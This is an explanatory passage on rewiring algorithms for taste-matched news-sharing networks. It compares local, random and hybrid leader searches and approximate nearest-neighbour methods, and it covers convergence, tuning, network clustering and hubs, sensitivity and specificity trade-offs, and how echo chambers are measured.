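Local search can save work by looking at only one leader's contacts. The system finds Ana's most similar leader and replaces her worst leader with one of that person's leaders, chosen at random. Medo and colleagues called this "best authority's random authority," and Wei and colleagues called it "best's random leader." If the system doesn't store similarity scores, finding the best leader takes L comparisons per user, one for each leader. With ten leaders each, that makes 30,030 comparisons for 3,003 users and 100 million for ten million users, a tenth as many as full local search needs.

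This method can replace a leader with a worse one, because neither description of it requires the new leader to be better. In the example, Carl is Ana's best leader, and a random pick from his leaders could give her Gus, at 0.20, instead of Dora, at 0.30. An implementer can add this requirement with one more comparison per user, but the pool would still contain at most ten people, all chosen by Carl.

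Wei and colleagues instead improved random rewiring by having the system keep picking random users until it finds one who is more similar to Ana than her worst leader, or until it has made v attempts. They named this the Las Vegas algorithm, after a class of algorithms that keep making random choices until they succeed. With v at 50, one round takes at most 150,150 comparisons for 3,003 users, about half as many as local rewiring. For ten million users, the maximum is 500 million.

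The system usually needs fewer than 50 comparisons early on, when most users have bad leaders. If one user in five is more similar to Ana than Dora is, it needs about five draws on average. Later, improvements are rare. If only one user in a thousand would be better than Ana's worst leader, then about 95% of the time the system makes all 50 comparisons without finding a better one.

The algorithm also stops at the first improvement it finds. A user at 0.31 would replace Dora and end the search, even if the next draw would have been Finn. Local rewiring makes better use of each round because it compares everyone in its pool before choosing, but it can't search outside the neighborhood. Whether that advantage outweighs the limitation depends on how the network develops over many rounds.

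### Approximate search over everyone

In 2011, Cimini and colleagues called centralized search "almost unfeasible" for large networks. An exact comparison of every pair of users is still almost unfeasible, but a system can now find most of a user's closest matches without one.

NN-Descent, the algorithm introduced in *Efficient K-Nearest Neighbor Graph Construction for Generic Similarity Measures* (Dong, Charikar and Li, 2011), is a form of local rewiring. It was designed to find the most similar items for every item in a large collection, such as images or texts. It gives each item a random list of neighbors, then repeatedly checks the neighbors of its neighbors for more similar items. It follows links in both directions, so it searches the equivalent of the whole second layer, and it limits the backward lists by sampling.

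Dong and colleagues also explain why this can work from a random start. If all of an item's current neighbors lie within some distance of it, their neighbors are likely to include enough items within half that distance. Each round then halves the search radius, provided every item has enough links. In their experiments, the work grew roughly as the number of items to the power of 1.14, so doubling the number of users would multiply the work by about 2.2, compared with four for an exact search. The algorithm typically found more than 90% of the true nearest neighbors.

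NN-Descent works with any similarity measure, including the agreement formula. But it assumes that the system can score any pair at any time and that scores don't change, so it skips pairs it has already compared. In a news network, many pairs have no shared ratings, and the scores of the other pairs change as people read. Some repeated comparisons are therefore useful, and the published results probably overstate how well the method would work for news readers.

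Hardware has improved much since then. In *SOLANET*, Iwabuchi, Steil and colleagues (2026) found 32 approximate nearest neighbors for each of 100 million points in 1,207 seconds on a single processor. Finding 20 neighbors for each of a billion points took 84 seconds on 512 processors of a supercomputer. Ten million users is a small problem by this standard. The share of true neighbors found ranged from 99% on several test collections to about 80% on one called NYTimes.

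The software requires each user to be represented by a fixed-length list of numbers, like the simulation's taste vectors. Real users have only their ratings, so an operator would first need to train a model to turn each person's history into such a list, called an embedding. Similar people would get similar embeddings. The system could then search these for a few hundred candidates per user and apply the agreement formula only to those candidates. The quality of the matches would depend on how well the embeddings captured taste.

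Snapchat has made this change for friend suggestions. *GiGL* (2025) reports that the company used to find candidates mainly by following links, for example to friends of friends. It then began calculating embeddings for all users daily and running an approximate search over them, which became its largest source of candidates. Searching from a user's own embedding limited the variety of candidates and missed relevant people, so Snapchat now searches from the embeddings of the user's friends. This search is partly local because it starts from existing contacts, but it can reach people not connected to the user through any chain of friends. Snapchat aims to find people's real-life friends, so its success doesn't show that the same search would find good sources of news.

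### One name, several rules

The papers on rewiring use the same names for different methods, which can make their results look more comparable than they are.

"Global" rewiring in the 2010 paper by Cimini and colleagues replaces all of a user's leaders at once with the most similar users in the network. In their 2011 paper, it replaces only the worst leader. Both versions make the same number of comparisons per round, but the second may need up to ten rounds to do what the first can do in one. Medo and colleagues called the all-at-once version "optimal" updating. Wei and colleagues called a version that replaces one leader at a time "Global Memory Based".

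The meaning of "hybrid" varies even more. The 2010 version combines 10% random draws with a search among leaders' leaders. Chen and colleagues kept the 10% but added followers to the local pool. Both versions are mostly local, but Wei and colleagues' version is mostly random. In theirs, 75% of updates are random draws, and the other 25% use a random leader of the best leader.

Random rewiring also has two versions. In most of the papers, Ana accepts the randomly drawn user only if that user is more similar to her than the leader at risk. Wei and colleagues call this "selective random." In their "pure random" version, she accepts anyone, so a round can leave her with a less similar leader.

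Outside this group of papers, "global" and "local" can have little to do with taste scores. In *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026), "global" rewiring links a person to a random user who holds the same opinion, and "local" rewiring links them to a like-minded neighbor of a neighbor.

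## How fast each strategy converges and how to tune it

In the 2011 comparison by Cimini and colleagues, searching the whole network matched users best. Searching only each user's leaders' leaders and followers, and picking at random one time in ten, did almost as well.

### The standard test

The simulation has 3,003 users and 14 topics. Each user likes six topics, with one user for every possible set of six. Everyone starts with ten random leaders. At each time step, a user has a 5% chance of logging in. Users who log in read the top three stories on their lists and have a 2% chance of submitting a story about the six topics they like. Stories have no quality score here, so a reader approves any story that covers at least three of their topics.

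Two measures track progress. The approval fraction is the share of news items read that the readers liked. Average differences is the mean number of taste-vector entries in which users differ from their leaders. Simple counting gives the values of both for a random network, which serve as a baseline. The table sorts the other 3,002 users by how many topics they share with Ana.

| Topics shared with Ana | Number of users | Entries that differ | Does Ana like their stories? |
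|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 420 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 1,120 | 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 1,050 | 8 | No |
| 1 | 336 | 10 | No |
| 0 | 28 | 12 | No |

The top row contains Ana's taste-mates. Each of their taste vectors has one of her six topics replaced by one of the eight others, which gives 6 × 8 = 48 possibilities. Since no two users are identical, the average number of differences cannot be lower than two.

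A random user likes each of Ana's six topics with a probability of 6/14, so the two share 2.57 topics on average. Each then likes 3.43 topics that the other doesn't, so their vectors differ in about 6.86 entries, which is the value at the start of a run. Ana likes the stories of everyone in the first three rows, or 1,588 of 3,002 users, so the approval fraction would be 0.529 if the system distributed stories at random.

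### Results once the network settles

The hybrid versions below all draw at random in 10% of cases and otherwise search the pool named in the table. The last column follows from the average differences. A leader who isn't a taste-mate differs from the follower in at least four entries, so an average of 2.35 means at least 82% of links lead to taste-mates.

| Strategy | Approval fraction | Average differences | Links to taste-mates, at least |
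|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.870 | 2.35 | 82% |
| Hybrid, second layer and followers | 0.870 | 2.35 | 82% |
| Hybrid, leaders' leaders and followers | 0.866 | 2.43 | 78% |
| Hybrid, leaders' leaders only | 0.735 | 2.54 | 73% |
| Random | 0.739 | 2.86 | 57% |
| Hybrid, followers only | 0.670 | 3.85 | 7% |

Global search raises the approval fraction by 0.341 over random recommendation. The hybrid that searches leaders' leaders and followers achieves 99% of that gain, and the remaining gap is within the margin of error. The gap between the two strategies in average differences is small but probably real.

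Matching alone doesn't explain the approval figures. Removing followers from the pool raises average differences only from 2.43 to 2.54, but approval falls by 13 percentage points, to about the same level as under random search. In the three strategies with high approval, 61% to 65% of links run both ways, compared with only 12% or 13% under random search and the search of leaders' leaders alone.

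Cimini and colleagues called the improvement from adding followers surprising. A plausible explanation, though not one they gave in these terms, is that two-way links slow a story's movement away from its author's tastes. If everyone follows taste-mates, tastes change by at most one topic per link. Readers up to three links from the author are then certain to approve the story, but those farther away may share only two of its topics. When links run both ways, many of a reader's followers have already seen the story, so it reaches people with different tastes more slowly.

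### Why random search is slow

Ana has 48 taste-mates among 3,002 other users, so a random draw finds one 1.6% of the time. Finding the first takes about 63 rounds on average, and finding ten takes about 690, since each success leaves fewer to find. Rounds happen every ten time steps, so finding ten takes about 6,900 steps, even if the system recognizes every taste-mate it draws.

Often it can't, because a random candidate usually comes from a distant part of the network and may have read few of the same stories as Ana.

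Local search improves these odds because two people who share a taste-mate are more likely to be taste-mates themselves. Suppose Ben is Ana's taste-mate. Of his 47 other taste-mates, 12 are also Ana's, which is 26%, or 16 times the rate among random users. The other 35 share four topics with her. *K-Nearest Neighbor Approximation Via the Friend-of-a-Friend Principle* (Baron and Darling, 2019) analyzes searches that rely on this effect. It also shows that if each person ranked everyone else at random, a friend's recommendations would be no better than a stranger's, and the search would do worse than checking everybody.

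### Waiting for ratings

Even an efficient search can't identify similar users until there is evidence of their similarity. Baron and Darling ran a friend-of-a-friend search on collections of 20,000 to 2 million items whose similarities were available from the start. It always finished within 2 logₖ n rounds, where n is the number of items and k is the number of neighbors per item. For 3,003 users with ten leaders each, this gives a limit of seven rounds. *Scalable network reconstruction in subquadratic time* (2024) gives a similar limit. The intuitive reason is that information about any item needs only a few steps to cross a random network and return.

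The news system needs at least ten rounds because it replaces one leader at a time. It takes far longer in practice, mostly because ratings are slow to collect. A user reads an average of 0.15 stories per time step, or 1.5 between rewirings. On a random sample of stories, taste-mates agree 77% of the time, while users who share four topics agree 65% of the time. With 100 stories in common, chance typically shifts the gap between two such rates by about six points, so even 100 ratings only just separate the two groups. Ana takes about 670 time steps to read that many stories.

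This is why rewiring more often would barely speed up convergence, as Cimini and colleagues noted in 2010. Giving new users better first leaders may be the quickest improvement. Medo and colleagues suggested asking new users about their interests and choosing leaders to match. Users would then get more suitable news from the first day, and those with similar interests would sooner have stories in common.

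### Why purely local search gets stuck

The dead end that kept Finn out of Ana's reach also appeared in the 2010 simulations, where purely local search was the only one of four strategies that didn't approach the optimum. How far short it fell varied from run to run and depended heavily on how many taste-mates each user had relative to the network's size.

Wei and colleagues found that the trap also limits the evidence of which users are similar. Their "best's random leader" method soon produced tight groups in which news circulated without spreading further. Users in different groups then rarely read and rated the same stories, so the system couldn't discover that they were similar and create the missing links between them.

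Convergence also depends on how tastes are arranged. In the simulation, one can get from any user to any other by swapping one topic at a time, so there is usually a path of gradually better matches. Voulgaris and van Steen tested a case without such a path in *VICINITY*, where computers find similar peers by exchanging lists of contacts, 12 entries at a time. In one test, each computer had to find the other members of its group, and all other groups were equally distant from it. Without random contacts, some computers never found their group, because once the groups around them had closed, the members of those groups could recommend only one another.

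### What followers and random draws add

Adding followers to the search lets the system use each discovery twice. Suppose Ana starts following Ben, who shares her tastes. Ben is now her leader, so she can find his leaders. Ana also becomes a candidate the next time the system looks for a better leader for Ben. If the system searched only leaders' leaders, Ben might never come across her.

The followers-only version did worse than random search because it spent 90% of its rounds on about ten candidates and made only a tenth as many random draws.

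Designers of general-purpose similarity search have reached the same solution. *Relative NN-Descent* (2023) describes a search that stops improving once every item's neighbors satisfy the selection rule. Adding reverse links, the equivalent of followers, gives the search new candidates and lets it continue. These links also tend to be shorter than random ones, so they are more likely to help. *GRNND* (2025) adapts the method, including its reverse links, for graphics processors.

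Random draws help with the rest, and one success can be enough because local search can then explore the new leader's contacts. In the *VICINITY* group test, the search failed with no random contacts and succeeded when one of the 12 entries was given to a random contact.

### Setting the random share

The best share of random draws changes during a run. Cimini and colleagues measured in 2010 how long the hybrid took to reach different levels of matching. Mostly local search was faster at bringing average differences down to 4.5, but more randomness helped to reach 2.5, because by then most of the remaining improvements were outside the local pool. They chose 10% random draws as a compromise.

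An operator could start the share near 10% and raise it as local rounds produce fewer replacements. New users could start at the low share, since the contacts of almost any decent leader will include someone better than a random stranger.

There is also little reason to replace a local round with a random draw. A local search of leaders' leaders and followers takes up to 110 comparisons per user, so adding one random candidate to every pool would increase the work by about 1%. Voulgaris and van Steen's full protocol similarly considers random and local contacts together in each round.

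The right share of random contacts also depends on the local method. The hybrid that Wei and colleagues tested used random draws 75% of the time, but its local part chose from only 13 people. Voulgaris and van Steen tested both a smooth grid and separate groups, and concluded that the right amount is difficult, if not impossible, to choose in advance. On the grid, an even split worked best, and random contacts alone were orders of magnitude slower. For a news network, 10% is a reasonable starting value if interests overlap gradually. If readers fall into separate communities, for example by language, a higher share may be worth testing.

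### How often to rewire

A system that rewires too often chooses leaders on too little evidence, while waiting too long means collecting ratings it doesn't need as users keep reading poorly matched news. Wei and colleagues varied the interval between rewirings and found an optimum between these extremes. With very short intervals, the choice of leaders got worse.

Wei and colleagues updated a user's leaders after every ten logins, which is hard to compare with the ten time steps in the standard test. Each user read up to ten stories per login and so could read 100 between updates, compared with an average of 1.5 in the standard test. The short interval probably does little harm in the standard test because the agreement formula lowers the scores of pairs with few shared ratings. The correlation that Wei and colleagues used has no such penalty.

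It therefore makes sense to count the interval between updates in ratings instead of hours or days. A daily update would come after dozens of new ratings for a heavy user and after none for an occasional one. An operator could wait until a user has rated, say, 20 more stories, and adjust that number by testing. The wait should be longer if the similarity measure doesn't penalize small samples.

### How many leaders and how much news

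For local search in the 3,003-user network, approval peaked at about ten leaders per user. With fewer leaders, news spread slowly, and users had too few ratings in common for the system to match them well. Users ran short of suitable stories and read unsuitable ones. With many more leaders, each story reached a wide audience, but the network no longer filtered stories effectively.

The figure of ten leaders comes from this network and won't necessarily suit another. One firm limit is the number of close matches a user has. Someone with 48 taste-mates can't have 60 leaders without accepting some worse matches. In the 2013 simulation where users differed in how many topics they liked, Cimini and colleagues gave everyone ten leaders, although some users had only eight taste-mates. An operator could instead give fewer leaders to people with unusual interests.

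The supply of news also has a lower and an upper limit. In the standard test, a user who logs in reads three stories and submits 0.02 on average, so the average story must be read by 150 people if everyone is always to have enough to read. Chen and colleagues measured about 148 with the same settings. That is three times the number of taste-mates an author has but well below the 1,588 people who would like the story, so good matching is possible. If submissions fell to a tenth, each story would have to be read by 1,500 people, and many readers would get news they disliked because there was nothing else.

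When there is too much news, people read different stories, so the system can't compare the readers. Local search works better than global search in this case because neighbors still receive some of the same items. An operator can also filter the news before it enters the network. Cimini and colleagues suggest extra filtering for this situation but don't test it.

Users log in once every 20 time steps on average, and at the usual decay setting, a story's score falls by 88% in that time. Faster decay might bury stories before enough people have rated them to reveal shared tastes.

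### When users differ in activity and accuracy

The hybrid's good results depend on users being equally active and never misjudging a story. In 2010, Cimini and colleagues gave users very different login rates and levels of error, and the network stopped converging. Average differences fell at first, then changed so slowly that the network was effectively stuck well above the optimum.

Their settings explain much of this. Login probabilities ranged from 1% to 100% per time step. The average was close to the 5% of the standard test, but the median was only 2%. About 9% of users had a login probability above 10%, and they did roughly half of all the reading. Active users were also more likely to submit a story each time they logged in, so this 9% supplied about 91% of the news.

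A user who logs in at every step can rate 100 stories in about 33 steps, but the median user needs about 1,700. By then, users with similar tastes may be following different heavy users and reading different news. Convergence improved when Cimini and colleagues made all users equally likely to submit a story at each login. This suggests that limiting how many stories from one person circulate at once may help.

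Medo and colleagues had earlier reported that heavy users' advantage mattered mainly at first and faded as the network approached the optimum. The two findings are compatible if the network gets close to the optimum, but it didn't in the 2010 simulations.

How much readers would suffer is less clear, because Cimini and colleagues reported average differences for this test but not approval. In the 2009 model, rating errors could make matching much worse while lowering approval only modestly.

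### Recognizing failure in a working system

Nobody knows real users' taste vectors, so an operator can't calculate average differences. The operator could instead count the leaders replaced per round, but that number falls toward zero both when people have found their best matches and when the search is stuck.

A spot check can distinguish the two. The operator picks 1,000 users, compares each with everyone in the network, and counts how many of each user's leaders are among the ten highest-scoring accounts for that user. With ten million users, this takes ten billion comparisons, or just under three hours at a million per second. If the full search finds many better leaders, local search is stuck and needs more random draws or a larger pool.

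The check will miss failures caused by a lack of shared ratings, including the one that heavy users create. To find taste-mates who have read too few of the same stories, the operator could give a sample of users the same few dozen stories, whatever their leaders approve, and compare their ratings. Many new matches would mean that the search works but the network is producing too few shared ratings for it to use.

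The average number of draws the Las Vegas algorithm makes before stopping is another indicator, and it takes no extra work to obtain. In the simulations by Wei and colleagues, this number approached the limit of 50 as the network settled. If it is still low after months, many users have poor leaders.

### Larger networks and real readers

In the 2011 study, the curves showing each strategy's progress come from a single run, so small differences between them may be due to chance. The final values in the table are more reliable because Cimini and colleagues give margins of error for them.

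The number of time steps a strategy needs is also a poor measure of its computing time. The 690 rounds that random search needs to find ten taste-mates take about 2.1 million comparisons in total, less than half as many as a single global round. Random search saves the operator computation but leaves readers with mediocre news for thousands of steps.

To test whether network size affected the results, Cimini and colleagues repeated the simulation with 43,758 users, who each liked eight of 18 topics. The hybrid that searches leaders' leaders and followers again performed as well as global search. Each user has 80 taste-mates, so a random draw finds one 0.18% of the time, and finding ten would take about 5,800 rounds. A taste-mate's other taste-mates are also the user's taste-mates 20% of the time, nearly as often as before. The advantage of local search over random search therefore grew from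 a factor of 16 to more than 100.

This is less certain to continue on a platform with millions of users. The simulated users are spread perfectly evenly, and Baron and Darling proved that a related search stays efficient at any size when items are spread evenly through a suitable space. But they also found that the basic method loses its advantage over checking every pair when the distances between items follow no particular pattern.

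Real readers are less regular, and some have thousands of close matches while others have almost none. In the 2013 study, where readers needed four shared topics to approve a story, the hybrid brought average differences down to 2.05 when everyone liked the same number of topics, close to the minimum of two. When that number varied, they fell only to 1.72, although the minimum was slightly above one. Cimini and colleagues found that the users whose number of topics varied were more like the people in their film-rating data, who varied even more.

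## What a taste-matched network delivers and what it withholds

Approval fraction and average differences describe the news people receive and the leaders they have, but not the stories that never reach them. In their 2011 comparison, Cimini and colleagues also examined the shape of the finished networks and counted how many interested readers each story reached. Stories reached far fewer interested readers in the best-matched networks than with random search.

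### Two measures of a network's shape

Reciprocity is the share of links that run both ways, and the clustering coefficient measures how often two of a user's contacts are linked to each other. Suppose Ana has one-way links with four people. They form six pairs, and each pair could have a link in either direction, so there are 12 possible links. If three of the 12 exist, Ana's coefficient is 0.25. The network's coefficient is the average over all users.

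The table gives both measures for the standard test, along with specificity and sensitivity, which the next part explains.

| Strategy | Reciprocity | Clustering | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Hybrid, second layer and followers | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Hybrid, leaders' leaders and followers | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Hybrid, leaders' leaders only | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
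| Random | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Hybrid, followers only | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

Good matching doesn't require this much clustering. If every user followed ten of their 48 taste-mates, picked at random, all links would be as good as possible, but reciprocity would be only 10/48, or 0.21. Two of Ana's taste-mates are each other's taste-mates 26% of the time, and one follows the other in 10/48 of those cases, so clustering would be 0.05. The hybrid that searches leaders' leaders and followers has about five times as much clustering, because it finds new leaders among the contacts of existing ones. Global search is almost as clustered, probably because people who already read the same stories have the most ratings in common.

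For comparison, Cimini and colleagues measured five real networks from data collected between 2006 and 2009.

| Site | Date | Reciprocity | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delicious (bookmarks) | May 2008 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Flickr (photos) | January 2007 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| LiveJournal (blogs) | December 2006 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| YouTube (videos) | January 2007 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| FriendFeed (microblogs) | September 2009 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

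More recent figures are similar. *BlueTempNet* (2024) reports reciprocity of 0.45 and 0.51 and clustering of 0.18 and 0.20 for two networks of users on Bluesky, a microblogging service similar to X.

The simulated networks look realistic by these measures, but this is weak evidence that real networks grow the same way, because Cimini and colleagues saw the high values in the real data first and then designed search rules to produce them. Site design also affects the figures. Zhou and colleagues note that a link on Flickr and YouTube recorded an accepted friend request, which probably raised reciprocity.

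### Who gets offered a story

Among users who would dislike a story, specificity is the share to whom the system doesn't recommend it. Among users who would like the story, sensitivity is the share to whom the system recommends it. Switching from random rewiring to the best local hybrid, which searches leaders' leaders and followers, raises specificity from 0.82 to 0.97 but cuts sensitivity from 0.32 to 0.07.

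In the standard test, 1,589 of the 3,003 users would like any given story, counting its author, and 1,414 would dislike it. Random rewiring offers the story to about 510 of the people who would like it and 250 of those who wouldn't. The hybrid offers it to about 110 and 40. Compared with random rewiring, the hybrid reaches about 210 fewer people who would dislike the story, but also about 400 fewer who would like it. The hybrid's sensitivity, the share of people who would like the story that are offered it, has a margin of error of 0.02, so the 110 could be from about 80 to 140.

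These figures count offers, meaning stories that reach someone's reading list, whether or not the person reads them. The average story gets only about 150 readers under either strategy. Going by the approval fractions, about 130 of those readers like it under the hybrid and about 110 under random rewiring, even though the hybrid offers the story to far fewer people.

The hybrid gives each reader fewer stories to choose from than random rewiring does. Between two of Ana's logins, users submit about 60 stories, and she would like 32 of them. Random rewiring puts about ten of these on her list, along with five she would dislike. The hybrid gives her two or three that she would like and about one that she wouldn't. She reads three stories either way, but if she wanted to read ten one evening, only the random network would have enough.

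The missing stories are also the ones most likely to introduce people to something new. Of the 1,588 other people who would like Ben's story, 1,120 are usually interested in only three of its six topics. Even if all 110 of the hybrid's offers went to this group, nine in ten of its members would miss the story.

The 7% figure is specific to this test. In 2013, Cimini and colleagues measured sensitivity, which they called recall, with readers who had to share four topics with a story, rather than three, to approve it. The same search method and agreement formula then reached 37%. Under that rule, only 468 people besides the author would like a given story, so reaching one or two hundred of them covers a much larger share. Sensitivity figures are therefore comparable only between systems whose readers are about equally demanding.

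### Why news stays near its author

According to Cimini and colleagues, clustering causes the low sensitivity. In a tightly knit group, a story has few paths out and takes a long time to follow them.

By a rough calculation, most deliveries under the hybrid go to someone who already has the story. About 130 people approve a story and forward it to ten followers each, on average. That makes 1,300 deliveries, but they reach only about 150 different people. Under random rewiring, about 1,100 deliveries reach 760 people.

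Clustering seems to matter more here than two-way links or close matching. The followers-only hybrid has the highest reciprocity, 0.85, but almost no clustering, and its stories still reach 28% of the people who would like them. Random search matches users only slightly less well than searching leaders' leaders alone, with an average of 2.86 differences against 2.54. But its clustering is only 0.03, compared with 0.17, and its sensitivity is 0.04, compared with 0.32.

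Searching only leaders' leaders also shows that withholding news doesn't guarantee satisfied readers. This method keeps stories from at least as many interested people as global search does, within the margins of error, but its approval fraction is no higher than random search's.

Researchers studying real platforms sometimes attribute the opposite effect to clustering. In *The Rise of Bluesky*, Seckin, Silva and colleagues (2025) found clustering orders of magnitude higher than in a random network of the same size, and wrote that such clustering helps information go viral. Both claims could be true. In the simulation, hearing about a story from five leaders instead of one moves it up the reading list but doesn't make anyone like it more. If real people are more willing to share what several of their contacts have shared, a tight group could help a story spread further.

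Bluesky users mostly react to posts by people close to them in the follow network. *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (Failla, Mesina and Rossetti, 2026) studied 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes from 2023. At least 80.6% went to authors within two follow links of the user. The expected share was 22.4%, based only on how many accounts each user followed and how many followers each author had. Bluesky's default feed showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order, so this pattern arose largely without an algorithm that matched tastes. However, the data include only posts that people reacted to, so they can't show how many posts people would have liked but never saw.

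### Why the designers accepted the loss

Cimini and colleagues judged the trade worthwhile because "false positives upset users but false negatives do not." A bad recommendation wastes Ana's time and may drive her away from the service, but she won't complain about a good story she never receives.

A critic of filter bubbles could agree that Ana isn't upset because she doesn't know what she missed, and still reject the conclusion. Not knowing what she missed also makes it hard for her to notice that her feed has narrowed. The operator won't notice either, because users can rate only what they receive, so the approval fraction can keep rising while the range of news shrinks. Ben may also mind that his story reaches 400 fewer people who would have liked it, even if none of them mind missing it.

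An operator can shift the balance by giving each user more leaders, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. To measure sensitivity in a working system, the operator could reuse the spot check that gives a sample of users the same stories, and count how many of the stories each person liked would have reached them through the network.

For echo chambers, though, the relevant measure is specificity, the share of stories readers would disapprove of that the network keeps from them. Sensitivity covers only stories they would like. If readers disapprove of stories because they disagree with them, a specificity of 0.97 would mean that the network keeps 97% of opposing articles away from the people who disagree with them. The designers wanted specificity to be high, but in that case a higher value would mean a stronger echo chamber.

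The simulation doesn't show that this happens. Its users disapprove only of off-topic stories, so the 97% is all news on subjects they don't care about. Their tastes are also fixed, because Cimini and colleagues assumed that preferences change much more slowly than people replace their leaders. In models that let opinions change along with links, populations can split into opposing camps.

### How a few users become hubs

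In the 2010 simulations by Cimini and colleagues, users who were both active and accurate became hubs, with far more followers than others. Active users who often misjudged stories didn't become popular, and neither did accurate users who rarely logged in. Cimini and colleagues compare this to a mechanism called "good get richer," in which people gain links because of their own qualities rather than because they already have many links, as in the better-known "rich get richer" mechanism.

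The follower counts roughly followed a power law, in which the number of users with k followers is proportional to k raised to a negative power. The exponent was about 1.5 under hybrid rewiring, so users with 1,000 followers were about 32 times as rare as users with 100. Under global rewiring it was about 2.0, so they were about 100 times as rare. Local search therefore produced larger hubs than a search of the whole network.

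The 2010 simulations showed that heavy users can keep taste-mates from finding each other, and the agreement formula helps explain why links to heavy users last. Suppose Ana follows a heavy user who shares four topics with her. They agree on about 65% of random stories, so after 400 stories in common their similarity is 0.65 × 0.95, or 0.62. A taste-mate agrees with Ana 77% of the time but needs 26 stories in common with her to overtake that score. If the taste-mate follows a different heavy user, the two may never reach that number. Dropping the penalty for small samples wouldn't remove the heavy users' early advantage, according to Cimini and colleagues. Pairs with no stories in common would still have only the token score.

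Zhou and colleagues found that very active users had an advantage only at first. Their model replaces a user's worst leader with a random person, who starts with a score of 0.5. The new leader keeps the position by sending stories the user likes. The user and the new leader don't need a shared history, which is probably why activity mattered less. Accuracy alone didn't make people popular either, because an accurate user with narrow interests suits few others.

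As the network in that model adapted, the average quality of what users read rose from zero to about 0.27. Fewer than 1% of all items exceeded that level.

The exponent in that simulation was about 1.63, compared with 1.78 for Flickr, 1.88 for Twitter, 2.13 for YouTube and 2.82 for Delicious. These figures can't show that good users become hubs on real sites. As Zhou and colleagues point out, we can't distinguish "good get richer" from "rich get richer" from the links alone, so we also need separate information about the users' qualities.

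Rewarding quality can concentrate attention more than rewarding popularity does. *Meritocracy versus Matthew-effect* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compares two models in which each person can follow only a limited number of others. In one, people follow someone they meet only if that person's content is better than that of everyone they already follow. In the other, they are more likely to follow those with more followers. Followers were more concentrated in the quality model. However, everyone in the popularity model starts at the same time, so it leaves out the head start that early members of a real site have and may understate the inequality that rewarding popularity produces.

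Xu and colleagues also found that follower counts on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, were more unequal than friend counts in Facebook networks at American universities. This is weak evidence about quality itself, because Facebook friendships, unlike Bilibili follows, require both people's consent.

Taste matching differs from both models because the best leader for Ana may be a poor one for Carl. It produces hubs mainly when some users have traits that make them useful to almost everybody. Recommending people to follow can add to the inequality over time. In the simulations in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (2021), repeated rounds of recommendations strengthened the "rich get richer" effect.

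### Users without followers

Each user follows a fixed number of leaders, so the total number of links is also fixed, and when hubs gain followers, other users lose them. Some end up with no followers. They still receive news, but what they post or approve isn't passed on to anyone. Cimini and colleagues call them dead ends and note that dead ends waste users' input and make the news in circulation less diverse.

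The similarity measure strongly affects how many users have no followers. In the 2013 simulation where users liked different numbers of topics, plain agreement left 0.6% of users without followers, and the like-minus-dislike measure left 7.0%. The shares were much higher in the networks that Cimini and colleagues built from film ratings. On MovieLens, they were 11.7% for plain agreement and 40.6% for like-minus-dislike, the most precise measure. On Netflix, they were 20.1% and 24.3%. An operator who chose a measure only for its precision could leave two-fifths of users without followers and see no sign of it in the ratings.

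Losing followers can also lead to losing more. One measure in the 2013 study divides the number of stories both people liked by the number the follower liked. Someone who likes few stories scores badly and starts to lose followers. Their news then reaches fewer people, so they build up fewer shared likes, while everyone else's totals keep growing. With that measure, 62% of users ended up without followers.

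Wei and colleagues warn that under purely local search, people in this position may stay isolated for good. Random draws can reconnect them. If one round in ten is random, someone draws any given user about once every ten rounds, however large the network is. The user must then score higher than that person's worst leader. This is possible for someone who keeps rating stories, but a newcomer has no ratings yet. The simulations avoid this problem by starting everyone with random links and about ten followers each, whereas new users on a real site usually start with none.

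Follower counts on Bluesky are very uneven. Smith, Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *A Blue Start*, collected nearly all of its follow links as of October 2025, about 2.4 billion among 36.4 million accounts. Of these accounts, 13.6 million, or 37%, had no followers, while the most-followed account had 28 million. That account is Bluesky's own, so its size has little to do with good judgment about news. Many of the accounts without followers may be inactive, since Seckin and colleagues found that only about 15% of accounts were active on a given day. The number of accounts without followers could therefore be a misleading measure of how much news a network loses because nobody follows the people sharing it. An operator should instead count the stories that these users post and approve.

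## Measuring whether a network is an echo chamber

Reciprocity, clustering and follower counts describe the shape of a network but not its users' views. To judge whether a network is an echo chamber, an auditor also needs to know those views and how much users see of opposing ones. Researchers define and measure echo chambers in many ways, so *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) groups the 129 studies it covers by both definition and measurement method.

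The auditor first has to find out who holds which view. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists methods such as analyzing what people write, adding up the stances of posts they like or repost, and training a classifier on labeled political text. Inferring views from reposts is risky if the auditor also uses reposts to define links between users, because some of the measured agreement between linked users then comes from the method.

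### Same-view links and chance

Suppose 80% of the links in a network join people who agree about the new road. If half the population supports the road and half opposes it, random links would join people who agree only 50% of the time, so 80% is strong homophily.

Now suppose 80% of people support the road and 20% oppose it. Supporters who pick leaders at random will agree with 80% of them, so 80% agreement is only the chance level for supporters. Opponents who pick at random will agree with only 20% of their leaders, so for them 80% agreement would be four times the chance level. Averaged over the whole population, the chance level is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

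*Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (2022) calls the lack of a fixed chance level a critical drawback of the raw share when groups differ in size. The E-I index, which subtracts same-view links from cross-view links and divides by the total, has the same problem. It is −0.6 in both populations above.

The raw share is still worth reporting, because supporters in the 80/20 population hear mostly agreement even if nobody chose leaders for their views. But an auditor who wants to know whether a rewiring algorithm caused this needs to compare the share with what chance would produce, and ideally to have both figures from before the algorithm started.

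### Assortativity

Assortativity builds the chance level into the score:

r = (S − C) / (1 − C)

S is the share of links that join people with the same view, and C is the share expected by chance, given how many links each group sends and receives. r is 1 when all links join people who agree, and 0 when same-view links are only as common as chance predicts. If 80% of links are same-view and both groups have the same number of links per person, r is 0.60 in the evenly divided population and 0.375 in the 80/20 one.

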